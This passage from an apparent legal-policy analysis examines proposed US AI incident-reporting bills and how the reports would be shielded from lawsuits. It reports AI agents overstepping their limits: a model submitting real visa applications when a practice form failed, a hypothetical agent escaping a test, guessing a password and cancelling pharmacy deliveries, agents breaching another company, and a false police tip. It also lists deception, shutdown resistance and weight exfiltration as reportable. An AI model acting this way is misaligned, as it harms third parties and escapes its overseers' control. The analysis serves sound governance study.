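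Such a trial would work best with companies that do not yet audit, which are also the ones whose behavior an audit law most needs to change. About 200 of them in each group would give EPA a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference between 10% and 20% in the share that start auditing. If the trial instead drew on all companies, and 80% already audit, EPA would need about 900 in each group for the same chance of detecting a rise to 85%.

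Hester hopes that experiments will settle the terms of a federal audit privilege. But if the courts adopted a nationwide privilege before those experiments were done, researchers would lose their comparison group, as they did when Congress created the patient safety privilege in 2005.

EPA also cannot stop a neighbour from demanding an audit report in a lawsuit, so its experiment would test a use restriction, not a full privilege. A state legislature could test a full privilege by introducing it in stages and drawing lots to decide which companies got it first. During those years, the legislature would have to justify to families living beside the plants why only some of them could use a plant's audit report in court.

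## Applying these models to AI incident reports

AI developers have begun to report incidents in which their systems did something nobody had asked for. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications with the US State Department. Hoefer (2026) reports in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the model's task was to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a live website and submitted it. The department processed none of the applications.

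*AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) notes that companies now decide how, when and what to report after such events. The White House wants to change that. Its new task force on advanced AI has told developers to report incidents, warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The same month, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for incidents during the training and testing of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. The practices call for root cause analyses and stronger controls before a system resumes work, and they give developers channels for reporting near misses to the government.

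As Hoefer points out, a plaintiff or prosecutor could use a candid report to prove what a company knew and when. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item from a software vendor, reports that the task force has urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents. Agencies might be able to do this without new legislation, but an injured person could still demand the report in a lawsuit unless Congress prevented it.

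### What a developer would report within seven days

Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas has proposed such a law in a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), or H.R. 9477. The Secretary of Commerce would have 180 days to decide which models and developers could pose significant risks to national security or public safety. A covered developer would then have seven days to report once it knew, or reasonably believed, that one of these had occurred:

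- The model tried to evade human oversight, deceive its operators, resist shutdown or gain unauthorised access to other systems.
- Someone stole the model's weights (the numbers needed to run a copy of it) or made a credible attempt, or the model tried to send them out itself.
- The model showed that it could materially help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons.
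- The model showed, unprompted, that it could greatly speed up AI research, with serious implications for security.
- One of these things nearly happened.

The Secretary could add further categories by regulation. The third and fourth items concern what a model can do, so a developer might have to report a test result even if nothing had gone wrong.

The first item excludes behaviour that appears only in a test designed to provoke it, if the model is not in production and the result does not indicate how it would behave there. This exclusion probably would not cover the visa applications, because the model's task was to fill in a form.

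The definition of a near miss is narrow. It covers only events that were reasonably likely, would have posed a serious risk, and failed to happen only because of luck, such as a user's lack of skill or a third party's intervention. A developer need not report an event that its own safeguards stopped. The voluntary federal practices are broader and cover any event that created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of an incident.

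Moran's version would limit the number of reports, but the government would learn little about which safeguards work. It would also let a developer argue that one of its controls played some part in the outcome.

Each report would have to give the date of discovery and any known or suspected cause, including a failed safeguard. Developers would have to report imminent dangers faster and add information as they learned it. The maximum penalty would be $2 million per violation, and each day of a continuing violation would count as a separate violation.

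### How subsection (d) protects the report

Subsection (d) combines several tools that Congress has used separately elsewhere. Under its first paragraph, the Secretary must set up procedures for keeping sensitive submissions secure.

The second is a disclosure exemption. The Freedom of Information Act would not apply to anything a developer submitted, and no state or local records law could require its release. The bill cites the paragraph of the federal Act that lets Congress exempt records by statute, which any statute passed since 2009 must do to qualify under that paragraph.

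The third paragraph provides that sending information to the Secretary does not waive any other privilege. A developer could therefore send Commerce its lawyers' analysis and still withhold it from a plaintiff. Without such a rule, the developer could face a dispute like Samsung's in Texas, where the attorney general argued that the company had waived its audit privilege.

The main protection, in the fourth paragraph, covers the report and any material created for the "sole purpose" of preparing or submitting it. Nobody may obtain these in discovery, put them in evidence or otherwise use them in a civil, criminal or administrative case against the developer that filed the report. The ban on using NTSB reports, by comparison, applies only to damages suits. H.R. 9477 also lacks the patient safety privilege's exceptions for some criminal cases and for employees who sue over retaliation.

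The same paragraph bars federal, state and local governments from using submitted information "to regulate, or to bring an enforcement action against" the developer. This goes beyond the aviation rule, which stops the FAA from using pilots' reports to punish them but lets it change its procedures in response. Read literally, Moran's bill would prevent Commerce from tightening a developer's obligations because of a hazard the developer had reported.

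Three exceptions follow. The broadest lets any agency use the information to "respond to, mitigate, or prevent a risk" to national security or public safety. Almost everything in these reports concerns such a risk. An agency could argue that a fine prevents the next incident, or that it needs the report as evidence when it asks a judge to restrict a model. Accepting those arguments would leave little of the ban on enforcement, so a judge might limit the exception to protective steps, such as warning a power company, but a lawyer could not promise a developer that outcome.

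Another exception lets the government use a report to enforce the reporting duty itself. For example, a report submitted in September that gives a discovery date in July is evidence that the developer filed late.

The last exception preserves liability that someone can prove with information "obtained independently of the report". Plaintiffs can still demand the developer's logs and question its engineers. But a regulator that has read the report may have to show that it would have found the logs anyway. The FAA's rule expressly covers information derived from a pilot's report. H.R. 9477 does not expressly address derived information, so whether it is protected depends on what "independently" means.

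The fifth paragraph allows the Secretary to share reports with other federal agencies, including intelligence and law enforcement agencies, and the restrictions still apply to the shared reports. The bill also requires the Secretary to inform ten congressional leaders and committee chairs about reports. The bill's definition of "agency" does not include Congress, so subsection (d) does not clearly stop a chair from describing a report at a public hearing.

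### An escaped agent and four documents

Suppose a developer tests an agent on a mock copy of a pharmacy chain's ordering system. When the copy fails to load, the agent finds the live system, guesses a weak password and cancels a day's deliveries. A patient misses several doses and is hospitalized. The patient sues the developer for failing to confine the agent to the test and the pharmacy for its poor security. A state regulator considers fining the developer.

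The incident would produce at least three of the four kinds of documents that the helicopter accident did. The original record consists of the agent's logs and an engineer's earlier message warning that the test machines could reach the internet. The outside report goes to Commerce within seven days. In the root cause analysis, the engineers conclude that managers read the warning and postponed the repair to keep a release date. The fourth document, an official finding on the cause, might never exist, because H.R. 9477 does not set up an investigator or require a public account of an incident.

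| Document | Patient's case against the developer | Patient's case against the pharmacy | Regulator's case against the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs and the engineer's message | Open | Open | Open, if the regulator gets them independently of the report |
| Report to Commerce | Closed | The bill does not close it | Closed, subject to the exceptions |
| Root cause analysis | Open if it had any other purpose, unless another privilege applies | Open unless another privilege applies | As in the patient's case, if obtained independently |
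| Official finding | The bill provides for none | The bill provides for none | The bill provides for none |

The root cause analysis will usually fail the "sole purpose" test. Engineers need to know why the agent escaped to prevent another escape, and managers need to know whether to resume testing. The voluntary federal practices call for developers to use incidents in this way, so a developer that follows them gives its analysis a second purpose. In the BayCare case, hospitals avoided a similar test because the word "solely" appeared in HHS guidance and not in the statutory provision at issue, but here Congress would be writing the restriction into the statute.

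A developer could respond by writing two documents, a brief one for its engineers and a fuller one for Commerce. Or it could put lawyers in charge of the inquiry and rely on attorney-client privilege, which the no-waiver paragraph would preserve. Schwarcz and colleagues found that this approach has led to less detailed written reports on data breaches. Congress could instead protect any analysis that a developer gives Commerce in full, even if the analysis has other uses. That would remove the reason for writing two documents, but it would deprive the patient of the document that best shows what the managers knew.

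The pharmacy column shows a different kind of gap. The shield applies only in a case against the developer that filed the report, so either side in the pharmacy case could subpoena the report from the developer. The patient's lawyer could not use it against the developer but would know its contents. If the patient sued both companies in one case, the judge would have to decide whether the jury could consider the report against the pharmacy but not the developer.

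Victims of an escaped agent may also get no protection for their own reports. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a proposal from the AI governance research group GovAI, discusses a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents breached another AI company, Hugging Face. H.R. 9477 would protect OpenAI's report in a suit against OpenAI if Commerce had designated OpenAI a covered developer. It would protect anything Hugging Face told the government only if Hugging Face were also a covered developer and reported on its own model.

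Reports to states also give plaintiffs a possible way around the federal privilege. California already requires developers to report some incidents, and a report to California is not a report "under this section" of H.R. 9477, so a plaintiff would ask for the California version. If the developer drafted one analysis for both governments, it would have a state purpose as well as a federal one.

### The FRONTIER Act and other proposals

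In a second House bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026), Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan instead propose safety rules for companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies would have to report theft of model weights, loss of control, catastrophic harm and certain kinds of deception by a model.

| | H.R. 9477 | H.R. 9925, July text |
|---|---|---|
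| Deadline | 7 days | 72 hours; 24 hours to tell law enforcement of an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Near misses | Yes, narrowly defined | No separate duty |
| Public-records exemption for incident reports | Yes | None specific |
| Bar on discovery and evidence | Yes, in cases against the developer that reported | None |
| Bar on regulatory use | Yes, with exceptions | None |
| Maximum penalty for late reporting | $2 million a day | $1 million a day |

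The FRONTIER Act labels its reporting channel confidential and directs the Commerce Department to limit access to staff who need the information. But its public-records exemption covers only the assessments that outside verification bodies would make of the largest developers, so Commerce would have to rely on general exemptions, such as the one for trade secrets, to withhold an incident report. State attorneys general could choose to receive the reports and could sue developers that broke the reporting rules. The injured pharmacy patient could demand the developer's copy of a report.

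In return, developers would be free from overlapping state rules. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names laws in California, New York and Illinois that the bill aims to displace. If Congress combined this provision with Moran's shield, a developer would no longer risk losing protection by writing one analysis for several governments.

Both bills lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it enacts them first. H.R. 9477 has one sponsor, a Republican, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists six sponsors from both parties for the FRONTIER Act, which was still in committee in September. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reports that one of the six, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted new rules on containing models after the Hugging Face incident. On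 November 19 Trahan released a summary of an updated bill and promised that the full text would follow, according to Targeted News Service. The new text may or may not add legal protection for incident reports.

Congress is also considering voluntary schemes. H.R. 9333 would create a programme at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) for reporting AI flaws, according to House Science Committee Republicans' *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*. *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026) describes a plan for the Defense Department that would protect people who disclose problems, though it leaves other details vague.

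The Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software, made a voluntary proposal called SAFE in August 2026. Because SAFE is not a statute, it cannot create an evidentiary privilege or an exemption from public-records laws. Companies could promise one another confidentiality by contract, but a judge could still order them to produce what they had shared. That risk might not deter every company from sharing, since airlines pool safety data without any assured privilege.

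### Proposals from researchers

Before these bills, Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Message Incoming* a voluntary national hub where developers and others could tell the federal government about AI failures, accidents and security breaches. They asked where an employee who discovered a dangerous capability would go to report it. Pilots and mechanics can report safety problems to NASA, and the hub would have served a similar purpose for AI.

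One of the four, Satya Thallam, has since suggested that Congress could create an incident-reporting regime. In *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time* (2026), Thallam argues that recent escapes came from faulty testing environments and that cybersecurity standards in use for years could have prevented them. If so, different developers are likely to make similar mistakes, and shared reports could prevent repeats even if nobody yet understands why the models behave as they do.

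GovAI wants thorough, independent investigations as well as reports, a role closer to the NTSB's than to NASA's. It notes that OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident to European authorities, but that EU rules did not require an outside investigation. Hoefer adds that GovAI would extend reporting to near misses and look for ways to encourage candid, early reports. An investigator with access to the pharmacy developer's logs could publish the fourth document that H.R. 9477 leaves out, and the patient could use it as a guide to the evidence even if the jury never saw it.

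The trade that Schwarcz and colleagues proposed for data breaches would also suit AI incidents. The developer could keep its internal analysis confidential if it disclosed specified technical evidence, such as the agent's logs and the settings of the test machines. This would work better for AI incidents than for many medical ones, because an agent's actions can leave a detailed electronic record, while the only evidence of a fall in a hospital may be a caregiver's memory. The patient would still lack direct evidence of why managers postponed the repair.

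### Pilots, engineers and companies

The aviation waiver protects an individual who could lose a licence, whereas H.R. 9477 protects a company. The engineer who left the test machines connected to the internet could still lose their job for admitting it, and the shield would not apply if someone sued or prosecuted the engineer personally. This could make the company's report less frank, because the report depends on what staff are willing to tell the company.

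The FRONTIER Act does little better in this respect. ARI objects in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. It does let any member of the public, presumably including employees, report an incident confidentially, but the July text has no protection against retaliation.

Supporters of legal protection for companies can cite better precedents than the pilots' waiver. The FAA offers relief to airlines that disclose their own violations, EPA reduces penalties for firms that do the same, and the patient safety privilege protects hospitals. But the FAA and EPA require companies to correct the problem to qualify. H.R. 9477, like the patient safety privilege, does not, so a developer could report the open connection, leave it open and still keep the report out of court.

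A developer could also protect engineers who report incidents from company discipline, as airlines do for their employees under the Aviation Safety Action Program, which they run with the unions and the FAA. Congress could make that protection a condition of the privilege.

### Too few reporters to hide

NASA can keep a pilot anonymous because there are many thousands of pilots, but only a handful of companies train the most advanced AI models, so a distinctive incident may identify its source at once. Anyone who had read about the visa applications would recognise a report about them even without the company's name. Removing more detail would make the reports less useful, as happened with the national patient safety database.

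The FRONTIER Act would require Commerce to send Congress and the President anonymised, aggregated information about incidents every year from 2028. If there were only three incidents in a year, the companies involved might still be easy to guess.

Developers may not need anonymity if the law limits how others can use the reports. Anthropic named itself when it disclosed the visa applications. A scheme can also remove engineers' names when it cannot disguise their employer, and can publish a technical lesson ("test machines could reach live government websites") without describing the incident.

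Another option is to collect reports from many more organisations. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue for independent reporting on open models and agents as well as the most advanced systems. Developers had deployed hundreds of thousands of agent tools by early 2026, and about half of the agents people downloaded could operate in unconstrained environments. Companies that use such agents could report failures with less risk of being identified. But their reports would reveal little about failures in a leading developer's own tests, where the incidents that prompted these bills took place.

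### Who would notice an unreported incident

A pilot who strays into controlled airspace knows that a controller may have seen it on radar, which gives the pilot a reason to file a report. When an AI agent misbehaves inside a developer's own systems, the only evidence may be logs that the developer holds, so the developer may not have the same reason to report.

Incidents that affect other people are easier to detect. GovAI says the public learned of recent ones through independent research and disclosures by AI firms, government evaluators and the companies that the firms' agents had breached. It sees this as a sign of gaps in some jurisdictions' existing reporting rules. California officials, for instance, concluded that the Hugging Face breach fell below the state's reporting threshold.

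Large penalties can make up for a low chance of detection. A developer that hid an incident for 90 days past the deadline could owe as much as $180 million under H.R. 9477. If reporting on time would cost $9 million in lost business and legal fees, staying silent would cost more on average if the chance of getting caught exceeded 5%. The Secretary could impose a much smaller fine, which would raise that threshold.

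Daily penalties also make it expensive to disclose an incident that was concealed. Suppose executives learn after three months that a team had concealed an escape. If the team's knowledge counts as the company's, reporting the incident now could expose the company to the full $180 million, and the report itself would be evidence of the delay. The Secretary must consider good faith when setting the amount, but the bill offers no fixed discount like EPA's.

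A harder problem is that developers cannot report incidents they have not found. Another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026, and the company detected it in late September. H.R. 9477's seven-day reporting period would have started only at detection, so the two-month delay before it would not have violated the bill. According to Matias and Zhang, after OpenAI's incident in the summer, developers quickly identified similar incidents at other firms that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. This suggests that some incidents go unreported because nobody looks for them. Legal protection makes looking less risky, but a duty to keep and search logs would address the problem more directly.

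### Commerce in NASA's place

Moran's bill would send reports to the department that can fine developers and subpoena their records, and the department could pass the reports to law enforcement. The FAA's own reporting programme had the same defect in 1975, and aviation groups distrusted it. No AI body yet has NASA's combination of technical expertise, distance from enforcement and a record of protecting people who file reports. NIST, which receives reports under the voluntary practices, writes standards and does not fine AI companies, but it is part of the Commerce Department.

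Capacity is in doubt as well as trust. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* predicts that the office receiving reports under that bill would be "unprepared" and "underpowered". If an office cannot analyse reports, it cannot send developers the warnings that make reporting worthwhile.

Supporters can answer that a company with lawyers will care more about the text of the law than about who receives its reports. Pilots in 1975 had only the FAA's promise, whereas subsection (d) would bind the government. That answer would be stronger if the exception for preventing risks were narrower. Congress could also let developers report through private bodies with no power over them, as hospitals do, and extend the legal protection to those reports. It would then have to ensure that the government learned of urgent dangers within the deadline.

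### Rewarding what the law already requires

Most of the schemes in aviation, medicine and environmental law offer protection in return for information given voluntarily. H.R. 9477 would instead require a developer to report and then protect what it filed. Kenneth Quinn's objection to similar plans for European aviation applies here, because disclosure cannot discourage a report that the law requires. The patient safety privilege likewise does not cover records that a hospital must keep for the state.

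However, Congress has also protected some safety information that companies are required to produce. Since 1910, it has barred litigants in damages suits from using the accident reports that railways must file. The FAA Reauthorization Act of 2024 extended confidentiality to information from compulsory safety management systems.

The best argument for protecting compulsory reports is that the law can hardly force a developer to be frank in them. A developer could satisfy H.R. 9477 with a few cautious paragraphs that list every cause as unknown. The near-miss rule depends even more on judgement, because the developer must decide whether an event was "reasonably likely" and whether only luck prevented it. A developer that feared lawsuits would tend to decide that it had nothing to report.

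This argument supports protecting the developer's analysis more than it supports protecting the basic facts. Congress could give plaintiffs access to the facts of an incident, including its date, the systems involved and what the model did, and protect only the developer's explanation of the cause. In the pharmacy case, the patient would learn from the report that the agent had cancelled the deliveries and how it gained access. The company would still have to decide whether the engineer's ignored warning belonged with the facts or in the explanation.
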